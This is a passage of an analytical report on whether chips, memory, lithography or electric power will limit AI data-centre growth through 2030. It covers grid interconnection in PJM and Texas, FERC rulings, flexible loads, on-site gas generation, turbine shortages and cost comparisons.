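| Packaging | 90,000–110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 | 25–47 GW a year |
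| EUV machines | About 315–365 at the end of 2026 | 90–104 GW a year |

The wafer figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate that TSMC shipped 400,000 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. The HBM figure follows from SemiAnalysis's estimates of memory demand. The packaging row is based on the assumption that a gigawatt needs as much packaging as it did in 2025, when the four designers used roughly 560,000 packaging wafers for 13 to 20 GW of chips. This row is the least certain because newer chips have larger packages. The last row adds the 65 machines planned for 2026 to the 250–300 that Patel believes were already in use.

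The supply of 3 nm wafers is probably the first limit. The 60% of them that go to AI in 2026 would be enough for only about 17 GW of Rubins. The industry shipped more than that because Blackwell chips, which use TSMC's older 5 nm family of processes, still outsold Rubin. As designers move to 3 nm, a smaller share of AI chips will come from those older processes. Making 52 GW of Rubins a year would take 1.8 times TSMC's total late-2025 output of 3 nm wafers, and making 100 GW would take 3.4 times.

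Memory is nearly as tight a limit as wafers and could become the tighter one. Fifty-two gigawatts would take about 1.2 times the 2026 demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and 100 GW about 2.3 times. This is a smaller increase than for wafers, but AI chips already use nearly all HBM, so their makers cannot get more by outbidding other industries. The next version of Rubin will have about four times as much memory per chip, but it will also draw more power, so memory per gigawatt should rise less than fourfold.

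Industry executives also disagree about which shortage comes first. Wei said in January 2026 that TSMC's wafers were the bottleneck, while OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said in March that memory was. Both can be right, because a company that has secured its wafers will next run short of something else.

### Will lithography set the limit by 2030?

Patel argued that cleanrooms and memory factories will eventually catch up, and that by 2028 or 2029 the shortage will move to EUV machines. He expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. That would bring the world's total to about 700 in 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, those 700 machines could make 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

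Altman's 52 GW would take about a quarter of that, which Patel considered reasonable because he expected OpenAI to have access to about a quarter of the Blackwell GPUs deployed in 2026. But Musk has talked of putting 100 GW a year into space, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each want about as much as OpenAI. Together, the four would want more than 250 GW a year. The supply of EUV machines therefore doesn't prevent one company from building a gigawatt a week, but it is too small to meet the demand from all four.

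ASML has since raised its plans above Patel's forecast. If it makes 110 machines in 2028 and again in 2029, between 620 and 670 will be in place at the start of 2030, enough for about 177 to 191 GW that year. Patel's 200 GW is slightly higher only because he included machines delivered during 2030, which will not run for the full year. He left out improvements to the machines, although he expects the power of their light source to rise from 500 to 1,000 watts. But some of the capacity will still go to chips for phones, computers and cars.

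The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested going back to TSMC's older 7 nm factories, which do not depend on EUV in the same way. He said that at the same numerical precision, a Blackwell chip is only about three times as fast as the 7 nm A100 from 2020. Dylan Patel replied that theoretical speed understates the difference, because large models run on many chips at once and lose time whenever data passes between them. On two Chinese models, Blackwell was about 20 times as fast as Hopper, the generation before it.

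That example also supports the other side, because Hopper and Blackwell come from the same family of processes. Most of the gain came from better design and networking, and engineers could copy some of that at 7 nm. Patel accepted that companies might use the old factories if they were desperate enough, but the chips would cost more and use more power for the same work.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast commissioned by Google DeepMind, is more optimistic. It expected the world's installed AI computing power to keep growing 2.3-fold a year. It listed chip supply among the more credible reasons for a slowdown, but found no compelling argument that growth would stop before 2030. Sales have kept up with that forecast so far, but mostly in years when AI companies could still get wafers and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones and PCs.

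### Ways round the shortage

In-house chips make Google and Amazon less dependent on Nvidia, but not on TSMC or the memory makers. When demand for Google's TPU chips jumped in late 2025, Google asked TSMC for more capacity, but Nvidia had already placed its orders. According to Patel, Google learned that it could have perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. OpenAI is also designing its own chips, and in 2025 it and Broadcom announced plans for 10 GW of them.

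Analysts cut their forecast for Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million, reportedly because of packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Adding Epoch AI's projection of 441,000 for the first quarter brings the nine-month total to about 1.7 million. Google would need almost 1.3 million more in the fourth quarter to reach even the reduced forecast.

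AI companies can also take wafers from phone makers. If a quarter of the 3 nm wafers intended for phones in 2026 went to AI instead, TSMC could make 700,000 more Rubins, according to Chiam and colleagues. By the estimate above, that is only about 2 GW, and the chips would still need memory and packaging.

New factories could add much more capacity, but only later. TSMC is spending $165 billion on six in Arizona, the first of which already makes 4 nm chips. Samsung has won orders for some of Tesla's AI chips, and Intel, with the US government's support, is looking for customers. Musk said in January 2026 that his companies had to "hit the chip wall or make a fab" (a chip factory).

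Patel says Musk wants to make a million wafers a month. If these were 3 nm wafers with 20 EUV passes each, he would need about 400 EUV machines, which is nearly four years of production at the rate ASML plans for 2028. A smaller factory is possible, but Musk would still have to wait for machines, as other chipmakers do, and his engineers would have to learn a process that TSMC has refined for decades.

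Keeping old chips in use for longer eases the chip shortage immediately. Leading chips are used to train the most advanced models for about four years after release, according to Epoch AI, and can then keep running models for customers. Meta is extending the planned life of some older data centres because it cannot buy new servers fast enough. This works well only while chips are scarcer than power, because older chips are less efficient. An H100 does only about 57% as much computing per watt of IT power as a GB200, so at a site with no spare power, each old chip uses electricity that could run a better one.

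### Are chips or power the limit in 2026?

CNAS argues that power was the most common obstacle in 2024 and 2025 and that chips took its place in 2026. In January, Wei said cloud companies had told him to fix the silicon shortage first, because they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier (quoted in Stratechery). Altman said in February that the bottleneck moved back and forth but was "again" chips.

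Companies' actions are better evidence about chip supply than their executives' statements. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and did not get it. In March, Nvidia moved some of its TSMC capacity from H200 chips meant for China to Rubin, which makes sense only if wafers are scarce. Patel says Google installs large numbers of Nvidia GPUs because it cannot get enough TPUs to fill its data centres, so Google evidently has powered space that still needs chips.

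Rental prices are weaker evidence. An H100 cost more to rent in early 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though much better chips had come out. That shows a shortage of computing, but the rental price also covers the building and power supply, and a shortage of either would raise it too.

Some evidence suggests that power is a tighter limit than chips. In late 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main concern, and Patel says data centre delays have kept several cloud companies from delivering all the computing they had promised. If 24 to 36 GW of chips shipped in 2026 while operating capacity grew by only about 14 GW, many of those chips must not be in use yet. The estimate of operating capacity is too uncertain to prove this, and some delay is normal because chips take time to install. A growing stock of unused GPUs would be the clearest sign that power had become the tighter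 limit again.

Across the industry, chips were probably a slightly tighter limit than power in 2026. The two shortages also affect each other. A company that expects to lack power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. If TSMC and the memory makers catch up with demand by 2028, the extra chips will need sites with working grid connections, many of which take longer to arrange than a chip factory takes to build.

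## Can the grid connect the sites in time?

A grid connection can take longer to get than the data centre takes to build. Crusoe had the first two buildings at Abilene running a year after it started construction on them. But in 2025, the local utility in Northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley" was quoting a wait of more than seven years for any new data centre above 100 MW, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*.

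### How a site gets connected

A large user first applies to the utility that owns the local transmission lines, stating where the site is, how much power it needs and how quickly its demand will grow. Many applications are speculative, and each one takes up engineers' time.

The utility then studies the request by adding the site to a computer model of the grid, simulating the hours of highest demand, and looking for equipment that would overload. Large data centres need further studies because their demand can change suddenly. PJM (2026), which operates the largest US grid, reported that data centres drawing nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators on 22 July 2026 after a routine disturbance on the transmission system. This sudden loss of demand affected voltage and frequency across the eastern United States.

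Engineers often have to repeat a study because they assume that projects earlier in the queue will be built and pay for their own upgrades. If one withdraws, the results for later projects can be wrong. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that applicants have withdrawn 72% of connection requests made since 2000. One repeat study raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

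If the site would overload the grid, the utility designs upgrades and estimates their cost. The developer can then withdraw or sign an agreement that sets out who pays and when the power will arrive. Building the upgrades often takes longest, because a new line needs land, permits and scarce equipment such as transformers. Quicker fixes include sensors that show when a line can safely carry more power and devices that steer power away from crowded lines. Supporters say these fixes often take one to three years, according to the *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states.

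The utility may then connect the site in stages, as Georgia Power will for OpenAI.

### Energy, peak capacity and transmission

The United States is not close to an energy shortage, in which power plants cannot generate enough electricity over the whole year. Its plants could in principle produce about two and a half times what the country uses, although solar and wind farms often produce much less than their maximum. In Texas, 42% of generating capacity went unused for half of 2024, according to Works in Progress.

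A capacity shortage occurs when too few power plants are available in the hours of highest demand, such as on very hot afternoons. A region can have plenty of electricity for most of the year and still have this problem. AI sites add to it because they run day and night, including at the peak.

In a transmission shortage, the power exists but the lines cannot carry it to the site. When xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so xAI installed gas turbines to supply power until the utility finished the upgrades.

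A region can have too few power plants, or the local line to a site can already be full, and solving one problem does not solve the other. A data centre that uses less power when demand peaks can ease a shortage of generating capacity, and sometimes a shortage of transmission too.

In Ohio, the wait depends largely on how much the existing lines can carry. OpenAI's Pike County campus should get its first 800 MW over those lines two years after the lease, but the rest could take six years. Another Ohio utility, AES Ohio, expects more than 6.3 GW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak.

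### PJM's shortage

PJM runs the grid and electricity markets for 67 million people in 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio. It has forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and that data centres will account for 30 GW of the growth, which is as much power as OpenAI wants worldwide by 2030. A later forecast lowered the predicted 2030 peak by less than 1 GW.

To secure enough power for peak demand, PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. The July 2026 auction, for the year beginning in mid-2028, fell 6.8 GW short of PJM's requirement, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. The auction for the year before that fell 6.6 GW short (FERC, 2026).

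Phillips, in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, reports that the July auction secured 138,318 MW, about 5% less than required. PJM says the shortfall means smaller reserves and more risk, not that it will be unable to serve its customers. The price reached the legal limit, but only 525 MW of the total was new capacity, so high prices have not yet brought new plants quickly.

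PJM now plans a one-time purchase of up to 6,831 MW, with contracts of up to 15 years. The new plants would not have to start operating until the year beginning in mid-2032, so the shortage could last several years. FERC accepted the plan in September 2026 but suspended it until 28 February 2027, partly because it was not satisfied with how PJM would divide the cost.

For now, PJM has little power to delay data centres. Its independent market monitor asked FERC to make new large users wait until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them, but FERC denied the complaint, according to RTO Insider.

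### How Texas and China add power faster

ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, had requests from data centres totalling 143.5 GW in October 2025, compared with a record demand of 85.9 GW for all uses. Even a fifth of those requests would be almost 29 GW.

Texas has an advantage in connecting new power plants. Its grid operator, ERCOT, lets a plant connect before the utility has finished upgrading the wider grid if the plant agrees to produce less when the lines are full. Other US grids offer this option too, but most developers there wait for a full connection because only that qualifies them for capacity payments, which plants receive for being available when demand peaks. ERCOT makes no such payments, so a developer loses less by connecting early. The highest solar output on the Texas grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, and batteries went from almost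 nothing to 8.6 GW.

Faster supply helps data centres by making them less dependent on plants still waiting to connect. Texas can also change its rules without federal approval, since its electricity market is largely outside FERC's authority. Under a 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, new users of 75 MW or more must accept power cuts in an emergency and disclose similar connection requests elsewhere in the state. ERCOT has proposed the same kind of disclosure for Batch Zero, its new process for large users.

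Connecting sites quickly has not removed the shortages. Crusoe still needed its own gas plant at Abilene, and ERCOT forecasts that it will not have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028.

China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of all the capacity in the United States. At Altman's gigawatt a week, adding that much would take more than eight years. Most of the new capacity was solar and wind, which produce far less on average than their rated maximum, so the comparison overstates China's lead in usable power. Even so, China is much less likely than the United States to run short of generation. China's state-owned companies also build long-distance lines under national plans, whereas an American line may need approval from several states and many landowners.

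### The case for flexible data centres

Utilities build a grid for its busiest hours, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. In 2025, Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that US grids could serve about 76 GW of new demand without new plants or lines if the new users cut back during the busiest hours, reducing their annual electricity use by 0.25%. With a 0.5% reduction, they estimated that the grids could serve nearly 100 GW.

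The method compares each regional grid's hourly demand with the peak it has already served. Suppose that peak is 100 GW and new data centres would draw a constant 10 GW. Whenever existing demand is below 90 GW, the data centres can run at full power. If existing demand rises to 93 GW, they have to cut their use by 3 GW. The researchers raised the new demand until a year's cuts reached the chosen limit.

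At the 0.5% limit, the cuts average 25% of the data centres' power, so the number of hours affected is:

0.005 × 8,760 hours ≈ 44 hours' worth of full power

44 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 175 hours with some reduction

Cuts last about two hours on average. At the 0.25% limit, cuts of the same average depth would affect about 88 hours a year. Accepting them would be well worth it for a developer if it let a site open sooner. Opening one year early would add as much computing as 0.5% cuts would remove over 200 years.

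However, the calculation does not account for whether transmission lines can carry the power to a particular site, or for the factories and electric vehicles that will compete for the same spare capacity. Spare capacity in one region may also be of little use to data centres in another, and two groups that promote grid technology told FERC that PJM alone could host up to 70% of future US data-centre development.

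The method also assumes that the plants and lines that met past peaks are available in every other hour. Their owners normally use the quieter months for maintenance, so some of the apparent spare capacity is already in use. Christopher Pilong, who directs operations planning at PJM, warned in October 2026 that data centres' nearly constant demand makes the grid harder to run in spring and autumn (PJM, 2026).

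Finally, the estimate depends on users cutting their power when asked. Data centres have traditionally promised customers nearly continuous service, so grid operators have had little reason to plan on such cuts. The Duke figures are best treated as an upper estimate of what cuts of this size could achieve.

### Have AI sites cut power on request?

A few data centers have cut their power use during peak demand. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (Lu and Xu, 2026) describes a field test in Phoenix in which software reduced the power of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours of peak demand while maintaining the promised quality of service. That cut was as deep as the average cut in the Duke study and lasted longer. But 256 GPUs draw less than a megawatt, which is less than a thousandth of what a gigawatt site would draw.

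Nvidia, EPRI, PJM and the data-centre company Digital Realty ran a larger demonstration at Aurora, a 96 MW AI site, which is less than a tenth of a gigawatt. The site followed the grid operator's changing power limits in real time.

The type of work affects how easily a site can cut power. Customers expect an immediate answer from a chatbot, and interrupting a frontier training run is expensive, but small experiments and data processing can wait. Lu and Xu simulated a gigawatt-scale site with all these kinds of work and a battery, using a standard grid model. Without their control system, the site received 9.1% less power than it requested. With it, the shortfall fell to 2.8%, and the site still completed 98.1% of its frontier training. That shortfall is still more than five times the higher limit in the Duke study, although the simulated grid was only a test case.

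Flexibility helps much less if a developer wants a permanently smaller connection, because the limit then applies in every hour of the year rather than the roughly 2% affected by the Duke proposal. Butt, Fatima and Li (2026), in *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers*, calculated that solar panels and batteries costing $100 million would reduce the connection a typical AI site needs by about 6%, or by 13.3% if its demand fell more at night. With a $10 million budget, letting 5% of the work wait an hour increased the reduction only from 4.43% to 4.84%, though it also made the battery about two-thirds smaller.

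The sudden switch to backup generators in July 2026 shows that data centres can cut their demand on the grid by several gigawatts very quickly. It was dangerous because the grid operator had not asked for it. The remaining problem is largely rules and coordination.

### What federal regulators ordered in 2026

In October 2025 the US Department of Energy asked FERC to speed up connections for electricity users above 20 MW. The department argued that FERC had authority over large users' connections to the interstate transmission system, according to the law firm White & Case. States have traditionally controlled how utilities serve these customers.

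On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators, including PJM, to justify their existing rules for large users or explain how they would change them. Each had 60 days to respond and could ask for up to 90 more. In its order to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large user as one that needs at least 50 MW, finishing connection studies within 60 to 90 days, and charging fees that would discourage speculative requests. It also suggested offering a type of service designed for users willing to cut their power use, and having utilities disclose upgrade costs so that other customers do not pay for them unknowingly.

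The orders did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules on Data* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). FERC claimed authority over transmission service and the studies for it, but left retail sales and the location of data centres to the states. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would impose solutions if the grid operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

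All six had filed proposals by 1 December, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The proposals differ too much to form a national standard. New England's operator, for example, would require users who want guaranteed service to bring new power supplies, while Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the operator in the central states, would limit the share of upgrade costs that other customers pay. FERC has not yet decided on the proposals, and its orders do not cover Georgia or most of Texas, where OpenAI has several of its largest projects.

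### Connect and manage

Under "connect and manage" rules, a data centre can connect before the grid has been fully upgraded if it accepts cuts to its power supply when the grid is strained. Users can volunteer for this arrangement, or the grid operator can impose it.

In January 2026, PJM's board proposed that new large users without their own new power supply could face cuts before PJM called on its emergency reserves. On 9 October, FERC rejected most of the resulting plan because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM kept a registry of large users, but it cannot choose to cut off data centres before homes or hospitals. FERC commissioner David Rosner said states should set clear rules on who loses power first, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting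 Chicago electricity customers*.

FERC has been more willing to accept voluntary versions. In June 2026 it approved a service that lets SPP connect large users for up to seven years before the necessary upgrades or power supplies are ready. These users receive power only when the grid has enough to spare.

PJM proposed its own voluntary services in November. One would serve users temporarily while they wait for upgrades. Another would guarantee only part of a site's power. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives the example of a 1,000 MW user that gets 900 MW from a power plant next door and buys 100 MW of guaranteed service, so PJM would have to plan for only 100 MW.

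Users of these services would have to show that they can cut their power within five minutes. GPUs can slow down within seconds, so the technology should not be the main obstacle. A user that failed to cut its power when asked would be suspended for 120 days, and a second failure would end its service. A company would therefore lose far more by ignoring a request than by accepting all the cuts in the Duke study.

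OpenAI made a similar deal in Georgia, where it agreed to use less grid power when demand peaks. A 25% cut would free 800 MW once the full 3.2 GW is available. Georgia Power both generates and delivers electricity, so OpenAI could negotiate supply and flexibility with one company. Even with that agreement, the first power will not arrive until 2028.

PJM also wants to study new data centres and power plants together, which would take 12 months instead of two years, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, had warned that combining the studies could cause longer delays. If the process works, it would cut the wait by a year, but much of a seven-year delay in Virginia would remain because utilities would still have to build the upgrades.

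PJM has asked FERC to rule by mid-March 2027 and expects to open the first application window in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. The first 12-month studies would therefore finish in late 2028 at the earliest, and any upgrades they require would be built after that. Developers in PJM that need several gigawatts by late 2028 will have to use connections they have already arranged, accept interruptible service where the lines can carry it, or generate their own power.

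## Can companies generate their own power?

Some developers now build gas plants next to their data centers instead of waiting for grid power. This on-site generation is also called behind-the-meter power because it is on the customer's side of the meter that measures the site's grid use.

Many developers plan to generate their own power only until they get a grid connection. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) proposes a schedule in which gas generators and batteries power the first buildings after about 24 months. The developer adds the main transformer by month 36, and grid power arrives between months 48 and 60. Some of the generators then stay as backup. xAI took a similar approach at Colossus 1 in Memphis. Other sites will run permanently on their own power.

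### How much on-site power is coming?

Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, from February 2026, covers 46 US data centres that plan to supply 56 GW of their own power, about 30% of all planned capacity. By mid-year, an updated edition by Cleanview's chief executive, Michael Thomas, listed 59 such sites with about 90 GW. That was just over 25% of planned capacity, so planned capacity at other sites grew at least as fast.

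Only about 2 GW of the 90 GW was operating, three-quarters of it at SpaceX's sites around Memphis. Another 1 GW or so was under construction, and 36% of the total had permits. The remaining 60% existed only as announcements or early plans. Thomas expects about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* projects 5 GW by the end of 2027 if many projects are delayed, and 13 GW if every project with a tenant finishes on time.

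Equipment orders point to much more growth after that. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, counted 75 GW of binding orders for on-site AI power, about 20 GW of them from the second quarter of 2026 alone. The energy research firm Enverus expects on-site plants to serve only 22.5 GW of new US data-centre demand between 2026 and 2030, about 36% of the total (summarised in Haubert, 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*). Both figures could be right, because developers order more generators than a site needs at any one time, some machines will arrive after 2030, and some projects will fail.

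### Comparing the power sources

Gas accounts for more than 80% of the on-site power planned in the United States, according to the Dutch bank Rabobank. Developers choose gas equipment largely by how soon they can get it.

| Source | Size of one unit | Delivery | Fuel | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | About 400 MW | 3–7 years | Gas, used most efficiently | Proven, but one failure removes a lot of power |
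| Turbines derived from jet engines | 30–115 MW | Once fairly quick, now much slower | Gas, used less efficiently | Proven, and can change output within minutes |
| Piston generators | 0.5–20 MW | About 2 years for a whole plant | Gas, used less efficiently | Many small units, with regular overhauls |
| Fuel cells | Small units in large banks | From 90 days | Gas, without burning it | Unproven at a gigawatt |
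| Solar with batteries | Any size | Depends on land and batteries | None | 99.2% availability at one small site |
| New nuclear | Up to about 1 GW or more | 5–10 years | Uranium | Steady, apart from stops to refuel |

Large turbines use the least gas per unit of electricity because a second turbine can run on steam made with the exhaust heat. Utilities want them too, so the wait is long. For Abilene, Crusoe instead bought 29 smaller turbines based on jet engines, totaling 986 MW. Other developers then did the same, and waiting times for those machines also grew. One developer placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power plant.

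Piston generators are easier to get because utilities seldom buy them. For the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage ordered more than 670, totaling 2.58 GW, according to Cleanview. That is almost 30% more than the site's planned facility power of 2.0 GW. The site needs spare engines because every engine requires a partial overhaul after about 20,000 hours, or two and a half years of nearly constant use.

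Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, which produces much less local air pollution than burning the gas. Partly for that reason, the developers of the Stargate site in New Mexico replaced their planned turbines with 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy. Fuel cells can arrive within months, but the pipeline that will supply the site missed its August 2026 date, and no one had started laying pipe by then. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and the full supply in mid-2028.

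Solar panels with batteries need no gas pipeline. Since June 2025, Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials have run a small data centre in Nevada on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. The data centre was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. At that rate, it would be down for about 70 hours a year, compared with about 6 hours for the average US grid supply.

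Supplying a constant gigawatt this way would take 5 GW of panels if they produce 20% of their maximum on average. Getting through 15 hours without useful sunlight would take 15 gigawatt-hours of storage, about 240 times as much as in Nevada, and cloudy weeks would take more. For now, solar is more practical as a way to save fuel at a site that also has gas or a grid connection.

New nuclear plants are five to ten years away, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, so they will do little to help meet targets set for 2030. Restarting closed reactors is quicker. Latitude Media's *The great electron race* reports that Constellation Energy and NextEra plan to do this to supply Microsoft and Google, but few restartable reactors are left.

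### Running without the grid

On a public grid, thousands of heavy spinning generators absorb sudden changes in demand. An isolated site has only its own equipment to absorb them, and AI training makes them large and frequent because thousands of chips start and stop work together. At Colossus 1, demand swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. These swings can wear out a turbine's shaft, so xAI added 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth them.

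Short circuits are also harder to handle. A circuit breaker trips when a short circuit causes a surge of current. Engines and turbines can briefly deliver five to ten times their normal current, but the electronics in batteries, solar panels and fuel cells limit their current to about 1.2 to 2 times normal. That may be too little to trip an ordinary breaker, so a site without engines or turbines needs extra protective equipment.

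Fuel cells also respond slowly to sudden jumps in demand. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that the New Mexico site could need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, compared with 58 MW in the existing precedent. Supercapacitors store a little energy and release it very quickly.

### Turbine orders and the shortage of blades

GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By October it expected to end the year with at least 130 GW under contract (dpa-AFX, *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger*). In December its chief executive, Scott Strazik, forecast at least 150 GW by the end of 2027, which would leave the company effectively sold out through 2032. Up to 60 GW of that would be mostly reservations, not firm orders (MarketBeat, *GE Vernova Raises Gas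 Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*).

Data-centre operators make up about 20% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*. Their share of the gigawatts ordered may be quite different, because a single order can be very large. SoftBank ordered nearly 8 GW for one site in Ohio, about as much as OpenAI's IT power at the Pike County campus. GE Vernova has already collected more than half of the price, although it will not ship much of the equipment until 2028 and 2029.

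GE Vernova plans to be able to make 30 GW of gas equipment a year by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* puts global turbine manufacturing capacity at 60–70 GW and orders at more than 100 GW. The order figure probably covers a single year, since GE Vernova alone has more than that under contract. If OpenAI used turbines to power the gigawatt a week that Altman wants to add, with 30% to spare as at Shackelford, it would need about 68 GW of them a year, or roughly all of that global capacity.

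Turbine factories cannot expand quickly, partly because few foundries can cast the blades that sit nearest the flame. These blades spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their own metal. They are made from nickel alloys, often as a single crystal, with narrow channels inside for cooling air. Many of the foundries that make them also supply jet-engine makers. Some blades take 60 to 90 weeks to make, according to Tom's Hardware.

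Musk said in August 2026 that the casting of blades and vanes (the fixed parts that direct the gas) was limiting turbine production. SpaceX has begun casting its own, which he expects to bring turbines online up to 18 months sooner (Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI*). That could help SpaceX considerably, but it will help other companies less unless SpaceX sells the parts.

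Piston engines do not need these large blades, so their makers can expand faster. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, expects to raise production from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030, and Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with off-grid data-centre orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier.

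### Solar-powered computing in orbit

Musk's idea of launching 100 GW of computing into orbit a year would avoid turbines and the grid. In a suitable orbit, solar panels are in sunlight almost all the time, so satellites would need few batteries.

Launch is the main cost. If the computers, solar panels and cooling equipment weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt, a gigawatt would weigh 20,000 tonnes. Today's server racks alone weigh about half that much. At $1,500 per kilogram, roughly the lowest list price for a large rocket in recent years, launching a gigawatt would cost $30 billion. A complete gas plant for a gigawatt of computers costs about $5 billion, so launch prices would have to fall to about $250 per kilogram for the launch to cost the same as the plant.

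Cooling is difficult because space has no air or water to carry heat away, so satellites have to radiate it. A surface at 60°C radiates about 630 watts per square metre. Radiating a gigawatt of heat would therefore take at least 0.8 square kilometres of two-sided panels, in addition to about 3 square kilometres of solar panels. This is physically possible because engineers could divide the area among thousands of satellites, but the obstacles are weight and cost.

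At 100 tonnes per launch, putting one gigawatt in orbit would take 200 launches. Musk's 100 GW a year would take about 55 launches every day. A few experimental satellites are plausible before 2030, but gigawatts of computing in orbit by then are very unlikely. The satellites would also need the same scarce chips as data centres on the ground, and failed chips would be hard to replace.

### Power is a small part of the bill

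In September 2026 Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 GW of gas generators from a Texas supplier, OnePWR Solutions, for about $3.4 billion, according to the Financial Times. Neither company responded to requests for comment, according to CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*. But Cybernews reports that OnePWR's financial adviser, Piper Sandler, disclosed a $3.4 billion sale to an unnamed "frontier AI lab", which makes the FT's report credible.

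The price works out at $2 billion per gigawatt, including engineering and construction. That is 4–5% of the $40–50 billion per gigawatt that the IEA estimates an advanced AI data centre costs, including its computers.

The real share is higher, because a gigawatt of computers needs more than a gigawatt of generators. With 25% spare capacity and a peak PUE of 1.4, Anthropic's 1.7 GW would support about 1 GW of IT power and cost about $3.5 billion. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a complete off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

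Crusoe's figures suggest an even higher cost. Its chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, said its data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including their gas plants, while a typical building without chips costs $9–11 billion. If the power plants explain the whole difference, they cost $8–10 billion per gigawatt. That is substantial, but still much less than the computers cost.

Running costs matter even less. Rabobank estimates that on-site power costs $100–165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90–95 for alternatives that use the grid. For a 1 GW site that uses 6 TWh a year, on-site power would add $30 million to $450 million a year.

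Analysts expect gas prices to more than triple in some markets by 2030, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on natural gas turbines*. One Texas supply contract implies that a gigawatt of piston engines burns about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day. At $4 per thousand cubic feet, that gas costs about $290 million a year, and tripling the price would add about $580 million a year. Getting enough gas may be a bigger problem than paying for it. Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing of growing competition for gas and pipeline capacity, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic, 3,4 miliardi per 1,7 GW di generatori a gas* (2026).

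Estimates of annual revenue per gigawatt of AI computing differ about tenfold. Holbrook and colleagues say selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion, enough to pay for a power plant in about 20 days. Thomas uses $10–12 billion. OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 was about $11 billion per gigawatt, which fits the lower estimate. Revenue is this low partly because AI companies use much of their computing for research. At the lower estimate, a $5 billion plant costs about five or six months' revenue, so it is still worth building if it lets a site open a year early.

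AI companies can outbid most other buyers of generators. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be nearly 50% higher than in 2025, and orders are still growing. One buyer of a resold turbine delivery slot paid 46% more than the original price, including all costs, to get a turbine years sooner.

### Where money stops helping

In December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues argued for Epoch AI, mainly on the basis of these costs, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky argues that companies willing to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too, and points out that xAI opened a 140 MW data centre in 122 days. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the opposite premise, that electricity is the most pressing limit on American computing.

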